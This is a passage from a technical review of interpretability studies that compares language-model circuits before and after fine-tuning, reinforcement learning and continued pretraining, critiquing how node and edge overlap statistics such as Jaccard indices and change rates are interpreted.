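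A systematic error in the scores can also make the two circuits differ if fine-tuning changes that error. When fine-tuning makes a model's output sharper, the gradients at the clean prompt may shrink more for some edges than for others. The gradient-based ranking of edges would then differ between the two models even if exact patching gave the same ranking in both.

Repeating the extraction with the same method doesn't reveal either problem, so the remedy is to use a second method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted circuits of equal size with ACDC and EAP-IG, and the Jaccard index between the two methods' circuits was 0.60 for Pythia-70M and 0.28 for Pythia-1.4B. In all five models, these circuits overlapped less than two ACDC circuits from the same token band did. Part of the disagreement is a difference in quality, since the EAP-IG circuits for Pythia-1.4B reached 2% accuracy at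 that size and the ACDC circuits reached 88%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover at least half of the full model's accuracy.

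## The 2025 finding that nodes stay and edges change

In a 2025 ICML paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues extracted circuits from a language model at eleven stages of fine-tuning on arithmetic. They concluded that the circuit's nodes mostly stay the same while many of its edges change, and they call edges the "primary drivers of structural adaptation". Their main measurement compares the rates at which nodes and edges change, but these rates are not independent, which makes the comparison harder to interpret than it looks.

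### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

The researchers wanted tasks that the base model did badly, so that fine-tuning could improve its performance. Their main model is Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. They wrote five kinds of arithmetic problem and varied the size of the numbers in one kind, which gives nine datasets.

| Task | Prompts | What changes in the corrupted prompt | Base accuracy | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
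|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 100 | 5,000 | the operation | 46.9% | 97.4% |
| up to 200 | 5,000 | the operation | 24.9% | 90.3% |
| up to 300 | 5,000 | the operation | 18.3% | 80.5% |
| up to 400 | 5,000 | the operation | 12.2% | 78.2% |
| up to 500 | 5,000 | the operation | 9.9% | 69.7% |
| Multiplication and division | 2,000 | the operation | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 5,000 | one term | 15.7% | 92.7% |
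| Least common multiple | 2,500 | the numbers or conditions | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Values of a linear function | 5,000 | the constant term | 32.0% | 98.6% |

The last column is for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the study's standard fine-tuning method. LoRA freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only those thin matrices. Their width is the rank, here 32, and a higher rank means more trainable weights. The researchers trained on 80% of each dataset and used the other 20% to extract circuits and measure accuracy, so each addition circuit comes from 1,000 prompts and each multiplication circuit from 400.

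They scored the edges at each checkpoint with EAP-IG, using five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, and kept the top 5% to get circuits with more than 70% faithfulness. Most circuits exceeded 80%, even before fine-tuning, when the base model got most of the problems wrong.

High faithfulness at that stage means only that the circuit behaves like the base model. On addition up to 300, it mostly reproduces wrong answers. None of the nine base accuracies comes near the 75% that the BlackboxNLP shared task requires before it looks for a circuit at all. The first circuit in each comparison is therefore a circuit for a skill that the model largely lacks. Wang, Hu and colleagues also measure faithfulness without subtracting a corrupted baseline. They define it as

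$$\left(1 - \frac{|F(M) - F(C)|}{F(M)}\right) \times 100\%$$

where $F(M)$ is the performance of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit, so their percentages are not comparable with those of Hanna and colleagues.

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what the addition circuits can show. Changing "12 + 7" to "12 − 7" keeps the numbers the same, so an early edge that carries only the numbers has nearly the same activation in both prompts and scores close to zero. The extracted circuit covers how the model uses the operator, but it may leave out much of the computation that adds the numbers.

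### The change rate

To measure how much a circuit changes during training, the researchers define a change rate:

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{10}}{10 \times S_0}$$

Here $c_1$ is the number of nodes or edges that change between the first and second checkpoints, $c_2$ the number that change between the second and third, and so on over the ten steps. These counts presumably include both additions and removals. $S_0$ is the number of nodes or edges in the first circuit. The formula gives separate rates for nodes and edges. In the three tasks that Wang, Hu and colleagues discuss in most detail, the edge rate is two to three times the node rate.

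The change rate adds up the changes at every step, so it differs from the overlap between the base and tuned circuits. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges, and at each of ten steps 100 edges leave and 100 others enter. If the same two groups of 100 edges swap places every time, the last circuit is identical to the first. If each step instead permanently removes 100 of the original edges, the last circuit has none of them left. The change rate is 20% in both cases, but the Jaccard index between the first and last circuits is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

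The researchers describe the base and final circuits as having high node similarity, but they do not report a Jaccard index for that pair. Their evidence for this is the change rates and drawings of the two circuits.

They also found that the number of changed nodes and edges falls from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy rises, which they interpret as the circuit converging. However, training usually changes the weights less as the model masters a task, and smaller weight changes reorder fewer edges around the cut-off. The decline would therefore appear even if the reordering had nothing to do with arithmetic.

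### Where the changes fall, and in which models

Most of the added nodes are in the middle and later layers, and the added and deleted edges are concentrated in the middle layers. The early layers hardly change. For addition, the tuned circuit's edges become more concentrated as the numbers get larger. For the other four kinds of problem, the circuits rely more on the later layers.

The shape of the graph does not explain the pattern. If edges are counted as in GPT-2 small, every layer of Pythia-1.4B has about 19,200 possible edges with an end in it, because later layers have more possible inputs and correspondingly fewer outputs. A random set of changed edges would therefore be spread evenly across the layers. However, Wang, Hu and colleagues identified the pattern from drawings, where long edges between early and late layers also cross the middle.

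The researchers repeated the analysis with other ways of fine-tuning. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that shifts rank during training to the weight matrices that seem to need it most. IA3 leaves the weights unchanged and learns factors that scale the model's internal activations. With LoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, edges changed more than nodes and the changes shrank over time on all the tasks, which were addition, multiplication, sequences, least common multiples and functions. IA3 produced the lowest change rates, which the researchers attribute to its small number of trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, gave results similar to LoRA's.

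The researchers also compared Pythia-1.4B with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B on addition and subtraction. The edge rate was higher than the node rate in each model, and both rates increased with model size.

These repetitions make it unlikely that the result is specific to one model or one form of LoRA. But they all use the same extraction method, 5% cut-off and change rate, so a bias in any of these would affect every repetition.

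### Why earlier studies found only additions

Earlier studies reported that fine-tuning keeps a circuit and adds a few components to it. Wang, Hu and colleagues contrast their result with two of these studies, both from 2024. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* examines how models keep track of which object is where, and the other study, by Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, examines IOI. Wang, Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the base model could already do. GPT-2 gets about 98% on IOI before any fine-tuning, so further training can only strengthen a mechanism that already works, but when the base model starts with 18% accuracy, fine-tuning has to build something new. Some earlier studies also fine-tuned on general text rather than examples of the task.

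The explanation is plausible, but the studies also differ in their models, tasks and extraction methods, any of which could explain the different results. The nine datasets allow a better test. On addition and subtraction, the base model's accuracy falls from 46.9% to 9.9% as the numbers get larger, while the prompt format stays the same. If missing skill causes the edge changes, the change rate should rise as the numbers get larger. Wang, Hu and colleagues report change rates for all five number ranges but do not relate them to the base model's accuracy. Fine-tuning also improves accuracy more at the larger ranges, so even a clear trend would not show whether the missing skill or the size of the improvement caused the edge changes.

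### Using edge changes to guide LoRA

The researchers also tested the importance of edges with a training experiment. They compared the circuits before and after fine-tuning, added up the edge changes in each layer, and called the five layers with the largest totals critical layers. They then fine-tuned the base model again using a method they call CircuitLoRA, which sets the LoRA rank to 32 in the critical layers and 8 in the others. One control uses the same ranks but picks the five layers at random. Another, uniform LoRA, uses rank 16 in every layer and has about 23% more trainable weights than CircuitLoRA. Each figure below is an average over five training runs.

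| Task | Uniform LoRA | Random layers | Layers with most edge change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition up to 100 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| Addition up to 200 | 87.8% | 87.3% | 90.4% |
| Addition up to 300 | 78.4% | 77.5% | 82.7% |
| Addition up to 400 | 77.9% | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Addition up to 500 | 68.3% | 63.7% | 70.6% |
| Multiplication and division | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Number sequences | 83.4% | 81.7% | 92.2% |
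| Least common multiple | 91.2% | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| Linear functions | 97.3% | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Average | 86.3% | 84.8% | 88.7% |

CircuitLoRA gives extra rank to the critical layers, which are those with the most edge change. It is more accurate on every task than giving extra rank to five random layers, by an average of 4.0 percentage points. Compared with the 84.4% average accuracy of rank 8 in all layers, extra rank in the random layers adds only about 0.4 points, while extra rank in the critical layers adds more than 4. The critical layers therefore seem to be good places for extra trainable weights.

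In the abstract of the ICML version, Wang, Hu and colleagues report an average gain of 2.46% over standard LoRA, the same as in the preprint. This is apparently the average gain over uniform LoRA in the table, which comes to 2.47 percentage points. Number sequences account for 40% of that gain. They also changed their description of the earlier studies, from finding that circuits "only add some additional components" in the preprint to reporting "only small circuit additions" in the published abstract.

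Differences in learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, make the result harder to interpret. Uniform LoRA used a rate of 0.0003 on most tasks. CircuitLoRA used 0.0004 or 0.0005 in the critical layers on addition, 0.0006 on number sequences, where it gained the most, and 0.0002 on multiplication, where it gained only half a point over both controls. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not say whether the random-layer runs used the same adjusted rates. If those runs did not, some of the advantage may come from the learning rate rather than the choice of layers. The researchers also report no spread across the five runs, so it is unclear how many of the half-point and one-point differences are real.

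Even with the learning rates matched, the experiment would test where the changes occur more than the claim about nodes and edges. To show that edges carry information that nodes do not, the researchers would need a version of CircuitLoRA that picks layers by node changes or by how far the weights moved. CircuitLoRA also needs the circuit of an already fine-tuned model, so using it requires training twice.

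A further experiment avoids part of this work. The researchers wrote two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, on which the base model scored 0.9%. They extracted a circuit for the two-step task and merged the separate addition and multiplication circuits into a union circuit. The union and the two-step circuit shared 470 of their top 1,000 edges, while the addition and multiplication circuits shared 357. Fine-tuning reached 67.2% accuracy with critical layers chosen from the two-step circuit, 65.5% with layers chosen from the union, and 62.3% with layers chosen at random. Uniform LoRA of rank 32, with more than twice as many trainable weights, reached 64.7%. The union is therefore a usable guide to where the combined task needs training, although more than half of its top edges differ from those of the two-step circuit.

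### Counting nodes and counting edges

The central claim rests on edges changing at two to three times the rate of nodes. Part of that difference arises because replacing a node also replaces all of its edges. Suppose fine-tuning replaces 5% of a circuit's nodes and keeps every connection among the rest. An edge survives only if both of its ends do, which happens for 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of edges. Edges then change at almost twice the rate of nodes, even though no connection between the remaining nodes has changed.

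If the nodes that enter and leave a circuit have an average number of edges, node changes alone would therefore produce a ratio of two. At a ratio of three, about a third of the edge changes would be rewiring among nodes that stay. The true share could be higher, because nodes that enter and leave a circuit probably have fewer edges than average. The researchers could measure this rewiring directly by counting, from their lists, the edge changes between nodes present at both checkpoints.

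Counting can also affect the comparison in the other direction. Even a few hundred random edges touch nearly every node of GPT-2 small, and a 5% circuit in Pythia-1.4B is much larger. If its edges are counted in the same way as GPT-2 small's, it has about 11,600 edges for the model's 410 nodes, or 28 per node. Each edge connects two nodes, so the average node has 56 edges. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not state how they count edges. If they give each head a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs, the circuit still has about ten edges per node.

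Two random circuits of that size would share almost all their nodes. Even if a node counts only when it has both an incoming and an outgoing edge, each circuit would include about 376 of the 410 nodes, and the missing ones would mostly be in the first and last layers. The two circuits would have a node Jaccard index of about 0.97 and an edge Jaccard index of about 0.026, so high node similarity would not be evidence that fine-tuning preserved anything.

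But if the node lists were this saturated, edges would change far more than two or three times as fast as nodes. When random edges are swapped in and out of a random circuit of this size, edges change roughly 30 to 60 times as fast as nodes, because a node drops out only when it loses its last input or output. The reported ratio is much smaller, so either the real circuits must include many nodes with only a few edges, or the edges of a node must tend to enter and leave together. The results for larger models are also evidence against saturation. By the same count, a 5% circuit in OPT-6.7B has about 75 edges per node, so saturation should make its node list even more stable than Pythia's, but its nodes changed at the highest rate of the three.

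The circuits the researchers counted may also have been smaller than 5% of the graph. For the drawings, they kept only edges above the 95th percentile of scores, and they describe the result as sparser. If they applied this filter to the 5% circuit, about 580 edges would remain, too few to touch every node. The paper does not make clear whether the change rates were calculated from the full circuits or the filtered ones.

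The answer also depends on how many nodes each circuit has, which the paper does not state. The node Jaccard index expected by chance is 0.67 if both circuits include 80% of the nodes, and 0.18 if both include 30%.

### What the perturbation check measures

Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how stable their circuits were by altering 10% to 90% of the prompts and extracting the circuit again. They define robustness as the edge Jaccard index between the original circuit and the new one. The altered prompts are still ordinary examples of the task. For addition, the researchers changed a number (7 + 12 became 7 + 15) or the operation (12 + 7 became 12 − 7). For sequences, they shifted every term by the same amount, and for functions they changed the constant.

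They ran the test on the base model, the fine-tuned model and a model with random, untrained weights. The two trained models had consistently higher robustness than the random one, even though the base model does the tasks badly. This supports their claim that EAP-IG finds something reproducible in the base model, rather than arbitrary edges, despite the model's low accuracy.

An untrained model is a weak control, though, because the MLP backbone that recurs across tasks in trained models would raise the base model's robustness even if the base model had no mechanism for arithmetic. Comparing the base model's addition circuit with its circuit for an unrelated task would be a stricter control.

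The check comes close to providing a noise floor, since it compares circuits from one checkpoint on different prompts. At low levels of perturbation it would overstate self-overlap, because the two sets of prompts are mostly the same. At 90% they are nearly separate samples, and the Jaccard index there is a reasonable estimate. For circuits of equal size it converts directly into a change rate. If the index is $J$, then

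$$\text{change rate} = \frac{2(1-J)}{1+J}$$

A robustness of 0.80 corresponds to a change rate of 22%. Méloux and colleagues found an average bootstrap self-overlap of 0.56 in other models, which corresponds to a change rate of 56%. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not make this comparison and use the robustness scores only to argue that the circuits are real.

The comparison would also need care because the 2025 paper's change rates do not contain this kind of noise in the same way. The paper appears to have used one fixed set of prompts for all eleven checkpoints, so two identical checkpoints would have a change rate of zero. The edge changes must therefore come from changes in the weights, but it is still unclear whether those changes matter for arithmetic.

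A small change in the weights can move weak edges across the 5% cut-off, and so can a new sample of prompts. To estimate how much these edges contribute to the change rate, a researcher could fine-tune the base model on unrelated text for the same number of steps and extract the addition circuit at each checkpoint. If edges changed nearly as often as they do with arithmetic training, most of the change would have little to do with learning arithmetic.

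### Two circuits in one untuned model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern without any fine-tuning. It describes two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small that share 64.2% of their nodes and 4.1% of their edges, measured by the Jaccard index. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with 96 in common. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt.

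These circuits came from a search designed to make them different. Chen and colleagues start with a learned-mask method in which each edge's number sets the probability that the edge stays in the circuit. All other edges carry zeros, a harder condition than the corrupted activations that EAP-IG circuits receive. For this reason the researchers use the term sheaf for a subgraph that works on its own. After finding one circuit $R$, they run the search again with an extra penalty:

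$$\text{loss} = \text{fidelity} + w_1 \times \text{sparsity} + w_2 \times \text{completeness} + w_3 \times \text{overlap}$$

The fidelity term rewards doing the task, and the sparsity term penalises every edge the circuit is likely to keep. The completeness term rewards a circuit whose removal makes the rest of the model fail. For the two IOI circuits, the rest of the model scored about 46%, close to guessing between two names. The overlap term penalises each edge already in $R$, in proportion to the probability of keeping it. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ scale the last three terms relative to the first. The researchers attribute the high node overlap to the lack of any term for nodes, which means the search is not penalised for reusing a head from the first circuit.

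They applied the method to nine sets of prompts. The table below shows four of them, with the node overlap that two random sets of the same sizes would have. The last column shows the edge overlap when they dropped the penalty and changed only the random seed.

| Task | Node Jaccard index | Node index expected by chance | Edge Jaccard index | Edge index without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
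| IOI | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.041 | 0.185 |
| Gender of reflexive pronouns | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.062 | 0.210 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.058 | 0.228 |
| Python documentation | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.110 | 0.213 |

The node overlap expected by chance is high because each circuit includes most of the model's nodes. The IOI circuits include 68% and 73% of the nodes but less than 4% of the edges. Two random node sets of the same sizes would produce most of the node overlap found between them.

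Wang, Hu and colleagues' formula gives an edge change rate of 195% and a node change rate of 45% for moving from one IOI circuit to the other, a ratio of 4.3. This is higher than the ratio they found during fine-tuning, even though the weights here are identical. Extraction alone can therefore produce stable nodes and changing edges when a model has several ways to do a task and the search finds a different one.

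This is evidence of what can happen, but it does not show that it happened in Pythia. EAP-IG does not search for alternative circuits, and on fixed prompts it returns the same circuit every time. The overlap penalty pushes the edge index as low as the search can get it. Without the penalty, two runs on IOI still had an edge index of 0.185, which means they shared about 31% of their edges. Chen and colleagues give no node overlap for those runs. They also tested EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, on IOI prompts that differed only in the names. The circuits changed with the names, and their overlap fell as more edges were kept. That test is closer to Wang, Hu and colleagues' method, and it again suggests that a large cut-off includes edges whose rank depends on details that matter little to the task.

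Both of Chen and colleagues' circuits work in the same model at once, so an edge that drops out of the top 5% after fine-tuning may belong to a route that is still intact but ranks lower than a new one.

Wang, Hu and colleagues' results support the narrower claim that the highest-scoring edges for arithmetic changed proportionally more than the nodes they connect, in three models and under four fine-tuning methods. Most of the detectable change was outside the early layers. The results do not show that the models kept their components and rewired them, because replacing some nodes along with their edges could produce much of the reported ratio. They also do not show how many of the edge changes helped the models learn arithmetic.

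## Head and edge overlap after supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and further pretraining

Wang, Hu and colleagues tracked circuits through training on arithmetic problems with known answers. Other researchers have compared circuits across other kinds of training, and several counted attention heads but not edges. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, but on new documents.

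### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tends to erase fewer of a model's earlier skills than supervised tuning does. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether it also preserves more of the model's circuits. They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it on science questions with supervised tuning and with Dr.GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and is trained towards those that score above the group's average.

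The circuits come from a learned mask over attention heads, which leaves out MLP blocks and edges. The mask replaces some heads' activations on a chemistry question with their activations on an altered question, for example one with the answer key swapped. Optimisation pushes the model towards the altered question's answer, while a penalty limits how many heads have their activations replaced. The selected heads are the ones that carry the difference between the two questions.

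In the starting model, the mask selected 297 of the 576 heads. The circuit had about 265 heads after supervised tuning and 296 after reinforcement learning. It retained 52% of the starting model's heads in the first case and 68% in the second. Since each circuit covers about half the model, any two of them would share many heads by luck. The hypergeometric average gives the size of this effect:

| | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
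|---|---|---|
| Heads in the tuned circuit | 265 | 296 |
| Starting heads retained | 154 (52%) | 202 (68%) |
| Retained by a random circuit of the same size | 137 (46%) | 153 (51%) |
| Difference | 6 points | 17 points |
| Excess over chance, as a fraction of the maximum | 0.14 | 0.34 |

After supervised tuning, the circuit shares only about 18 more heads with the original circuit than a random selection would. This overlap is about three standard deviations above chance, so the two circuits are related, but weakly. The overlap after reinforcement learning is about eight standard deviations above chance. The retention rates after the two kinds of tuning differ by 16 points, 5 of which are due to the reinforcement-learning circuit's larger size.

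Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe supervised tuning as a compressor because the tuned model's circuit is smaller. However, about 111 of the smaller circuit's 265 heads (42%) were not in the original circuit. *Circuit Condensation* reports much higher containment (93%), but this is between condensed circuits from different random seeds, so it does not show whether a condensed circuit lies inside the one it started from.

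The order of training complicates the comparison between the two methods. According to the method description, the researchers trained the supervised model first and then continued from it with reinforcement learning. If so, supervised tuning dropped 143 of the original heads from the circuit, and reinforcement learning brought back at least 48 of them. Reinforcement learning may undo part of the earlier change, or many heads may lie close to the mask's cut-off, so that each new optimisation keeps a different set of them. Neither explanation fits the researchers' plot of retention during training well, because both methods start at 100%, as they would if each had started from the original model.

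The plot also shows different retention rates. In the plotted runs, which had the highest scores on the new task, supervised tuning retained 63.5% of the original heads after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and 59.0% after two. Reinforcement learning retained 69.8% and then 72.5%. If the circuits were the same sizes as before, the final rates would be 13 points above chance for supervised tuning and 21 for reinforcement learning. The supervised rate differs by 7 points between the two sets of results, nearly as much as the 8 to 11 points that separate the methods after the correction.

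Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report self-overlap, the overlap between two masks learned separately on the same model. Learned masks need this control more than most methods do, because their results can change a lot with the random seed. Learning a second mask on the starting model, before reinforcement learning, would provide it. If the second mask kept about 70% of the first mask's heads, there would be no sign that reinforcement learning had changed the circuit.

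The circuits also come from different tasks than the forgetting they are supposed to explain. All three were extracted from chemistry questions, the kind of task the training targeted. The researchers measured forgetting on other skills, such as commonsense reasoning, following instructions and writing code, but extracted no circuits for them. A head that drops out of the chemistry circuit may still work as it did before when the model writes code.

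The reinforcement-learning model kept more of the original heads than the supervised model did, but its predictions moved further from the original model's. The researchers conclude that changes in output are a poor guide to changes inside the model. However, head overlap measures only part of the internal change, and the reinforcement-learning model may have changed more in its MLP blocks or in what the retained heads write.

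They also checked whether training changed the most important heads the most. They measured a head's importance by how much the model's performance fell when they disrupted it, and correlated this with the shift in the head's mask value. The correlation was −0.125 for supervised tuning and 0.022 for reinforcement learning. Because the shifts have signs, upward and downward shifts among important heads would cancel out, so training may still have changed these heads more than the rest.

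### Heads that appear after reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, counted the heads that seem to be new when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 336 heads, is trained to reason at length before answering. One of the trained versions was distilled from the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained the others themselves, with supervised tuning or with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method on which Dr.GRPO builds. They trained on OpenR1-Math-220k, a large set of mathematical problems with worked solutions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

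The circuits were built by scoring edges with EAP-IG on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, keeping the top 5,000, and then removing edges below a threshold of 0.1. The base model's circuit has 56 heads. A head counts as "emergent" if it is in the tuned model's circuit but not in the base model's.

| Training | Heads not in the base circuit |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
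| Supervised tuning on OpenR1-Math-220k | 34 |
| GRPO on OpenR1-Math-220k | 19 |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 20 |

As in the chemistry study, reinforcement learning changed the list of heads less than supervised tuning did. The counts here include only new heads, not the ones that disappear. Park and colleagues say that about two thirds of the base circuit's heads remain active after distillation. If that applies to the circuits in the table, the distilled circuit has about 37 old heads and 32 new ones, and its Jaccard index with the base circuit is about 0.42. A random circuit of 69 heads would contain 11 or 12 of the base circuit's heads.

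A head counts as "emergent" when it newly enters the list, which can happen without the head doing anything new. A circuit of 5,000 edges would normally involve far more than 56 heads, so the list probably depends mostly on the 0.1 threshold. A head whose strongest edge rises from 0.09 to 0.11 counts as emergent, even if all the scores rose together.

The researchers therefore also compared each head's share of the total score. If a head has share $p$ before training and $q$ after it, the measure is $(q-p)/(q+p)$. The heads with large changes broadly matched those that appeared often in the circuits. But the measure is 0.5 whether a share rises from 1% to 3% or from 0.01% to 0.03%, so a head with a large value may hardly matter.

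A more serious problem is that the base and tuned circuits come from different prompts. For the base model, the clean prompt ends with the opening of a typical base-model answer, such as a plan to solve the problem in Python, and the corrupted prompt ends with the opening of a reasoning model's answer. For the tuned models, the two are swapped. The comparison therefore changes both the weights and the text, and a prompt's wording can change a circuit substantially.

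Park and colleagues extracted circuits from Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written-out reasoning, depending on the prompt template. The circuit had many more heads with reasoning switched off, although the weights were identical. If the two circuits had come from a base checkpoint and a tuned checkpoint, the extra heads would have counted as emergent.

Different prompts could also explain part of the timing. During supervised tuning, about half of the new heads had appeared by step 100, the first checkpoint after the start, and most of them stayed. Rapid learning would produce this pattern, but so would using different prompts for the base model and the first tuned checkpoint. Extracting the base model's circuit with the reasoning prompts would distinguish the two explanations.

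The number of new heads rose and fell under GRPO, roughly in step with the reward. The researchers interpret this as a search in which training tries out heads and discards those that don't help. Without a noise floor, it is unclear how many of these heads were just crossing back and forth over the threshold. The learning rate in the main runs was also 40 times higher for supervised tuning than for GRPO, which by itself would lead to larger changes in the weights. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO activated many more heads in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after step 500, at an even lower rate.

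To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues set the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero and measured the model's accuracy. In one comparison they instead removed heads that were only in the base circuit. These are the results for the distilled 1.5B model:

| Test | No heads removed | New heads removed | Base-only heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
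| AIME 2025 | 26.6% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | 17.1% | 12.1% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 59.0% | 53.0% |

Removing the new heads lowered every score, but removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of use lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the 7B version, however, removing either group raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The lists of new and old heads therefore don't reliably show which heads the tuned model needs.

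The largest effect came from removing heads that entered the circuit during supervised tuning. Removing about ten of them reduced accuracy to almost zero on three mathematics tests. The scores before removal are those of the base model, so the researchers apparently removed the heads from that model. If so, the base model already depended on heads that its own circuit did not include. Setting a head's output to zero can also break general functions, but these heads would still have been important before tuning.

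### Following a circuit through pretraining

Before most of this work on fine-tuning, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits over the original training run of the Pythia models, which have 154 saved checkpoints per size. They extracted circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ranked edges by EAP-IG and searched for the smallest circuit that reached 80% of the model's performance with at most 5% of the edges.

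They then compared the nodes in each checkpoint's circuit with those in the circuits of earlier checkpoints, using a smoothed Jaccard index. Larger models had higher overlap and fewer sudden drops, so the researchers concluded that larger models form more stable circuits. On the pronoun task, the nodes sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

Smoothing makes such changes look smaller. The formula in the paper averages the values at two successive checkpoints:

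$$\hat{x}_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the Jaccard index at checkpoint $t$. Suppose the index is 0.8, falls to 0.2 at one checkpoint and then returns to 0.8. The smoothed curve never falls below 0.5, and the drop spreads over two checkpoints. The text describes a weighting over all previous checkpoints with a decay factor of 0.5, which would have the same effect on the lowest point and make the recovery slower.

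Comparing each circuit mainly with recent ones also hides slow change. If 2% of a circuit's nodes are permanently replaced between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, neighbouring circuits always have a Jaccard index of 0.96, but more than half of the original nodes are gone after 35 checkpoints. Checkpoint spacing also affects overlap. The first 11 Pythia checkpoints cover 512 training steps, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. Late in training, 1,000 steps are a small fraction of the steps already completed, so neighbouring checkpoints are likely to have similar circuits whatever the task.

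Tigges and colleagues also compared every circuit with the one at the end of training. Those curves rose over time but fluctuated more. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because the last checkpoint has an index of 1 with itself and the checkpoints just before it have nearly the same weights.

The study's results for individual heads are more informative than these curves about whether the mechanism changed. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on IOI stayed stable. The researchers measured how much of the effect on the logit difference passed through each step of the IOI algorithm. Across the models that learned the task, the share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It did not shift much as individual heads joined or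 left the circuit. The loss of head 4.6 would count as a change in a node comparison, although the model was still solving the task in the same way.

### Learning new facts

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, continued pretraining four finished models and used the final checkpoint as the reference. The new text was short biographies with made-up facts about 50,000 people, some invented and some real celebrities. The circuits recall a person's city, field of study or employer. The researchers scored edges with EAP-IG on 300 prompts per group and kept a fixed number in each model, enough for the circuit to reach more than 70% of the model's performance.

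| Model | Edges in the graph | Edges kept | Share kept | Edge Jaccard index expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,491 | 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 medium | 231,877 | 20,000 | 8.6% | 0.05 |
| TinyLlama | 742,996 | 50,000 | 6.7% | 0.03 |
| Phi-1.5 | 886,597 | 50,000 | 5.6% | 0.03 |

In all four models, node and edge similarity to the final circuit rose steadily during training. We can infer little about learning from this alone, because similarity would also rise if the circuit kept changing at a constant rate. For example, if a circuit replaced 5% of its edges in every epoch and never regained the old ones, the share of the final circuit's edges already present would rise from 28% at the start to 51% at epoch 12 and 100% at epoch 25.

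The shape of the similarity curve is better evidence. If the circuit changed at a constant rate, its similarity to the final circuit would rise faster and faster. Ou and colleagues found instead that the rise slowed after a turning point, at epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models, so most of the restructuring happened early. They kept the learning rate constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain the slowdown. However, the weights may have changed less once the models had memorised the facts, whether or not the circuit had stabilised.

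They call the period before the turning point formation and the period after it optimisation. During formation, the share of edges starting in the lower layers fell and the share from middle and deeper layers rose. In the GPT-2 models, the number of mover heads, which attend to the person's name, grew from nearly zero. Relation heads, which attend to words such as "lives in the city of", became less common. Random movement around the cut-off does not easily explain these shifts, because it should not favour one kind of head.

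The node curves are harder to interpret than the edge curves, because 8,000 edges chosen at random would touch practically all of GPT-2 small's nodes. Two circuits of that size could therefore have high node overlap even if they shared few edges.

Ou and colleagues then trained the last GPT-2 small checkpoint for ten more epochs on a new set of biographies. They report that more than 60% of the circuits' edges changed, but it is unclear whether this is a share of each circuit or is read from their plot of the Jaccard index. If it is a share of each circuit, less than 40% of the edges stayed the same, compared with the 25% expected by chance. If the Jaccard index fell below 0.4, the two circuits could still share up to 57% of their edges. Mixing some of the old biographies into the training reduced forgetting, which they attribute to reactivated parts of the old circuit.

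Yao and colleagues' 2026 study of invented concepts compared two tuned checkpoints. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-2 Large first on one type of knowledge about the concepts, such as their properties and uses, and then on another, such as the categories they belong to. They trained a second copy on unrelated biographies, followed by the same second stage. They then extracted a circuit for the second type of knowledge from each copy, using EAP-IG and a faithfulness target of 70%, and computed the edge Jaccard index between the two circuits.

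Across 20 ordered pairs of knowledge types, the more the first training stage had helped the model learn the second type, the less the two circuits overlapped (Spearman's rank correlation −0.76). Useful earlier training therefore seems to lead the model to a different circuit rather than help it reach the same one sooner.

Circuit size may account for some of this correlation. Yao and colleagues had found that concepts with larger learning gains have denser circuits, and a difference in size alone lowers the Jaccard index. Reporting containment in both directions would show whether the edges also differ.

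### Which of the results are comparable

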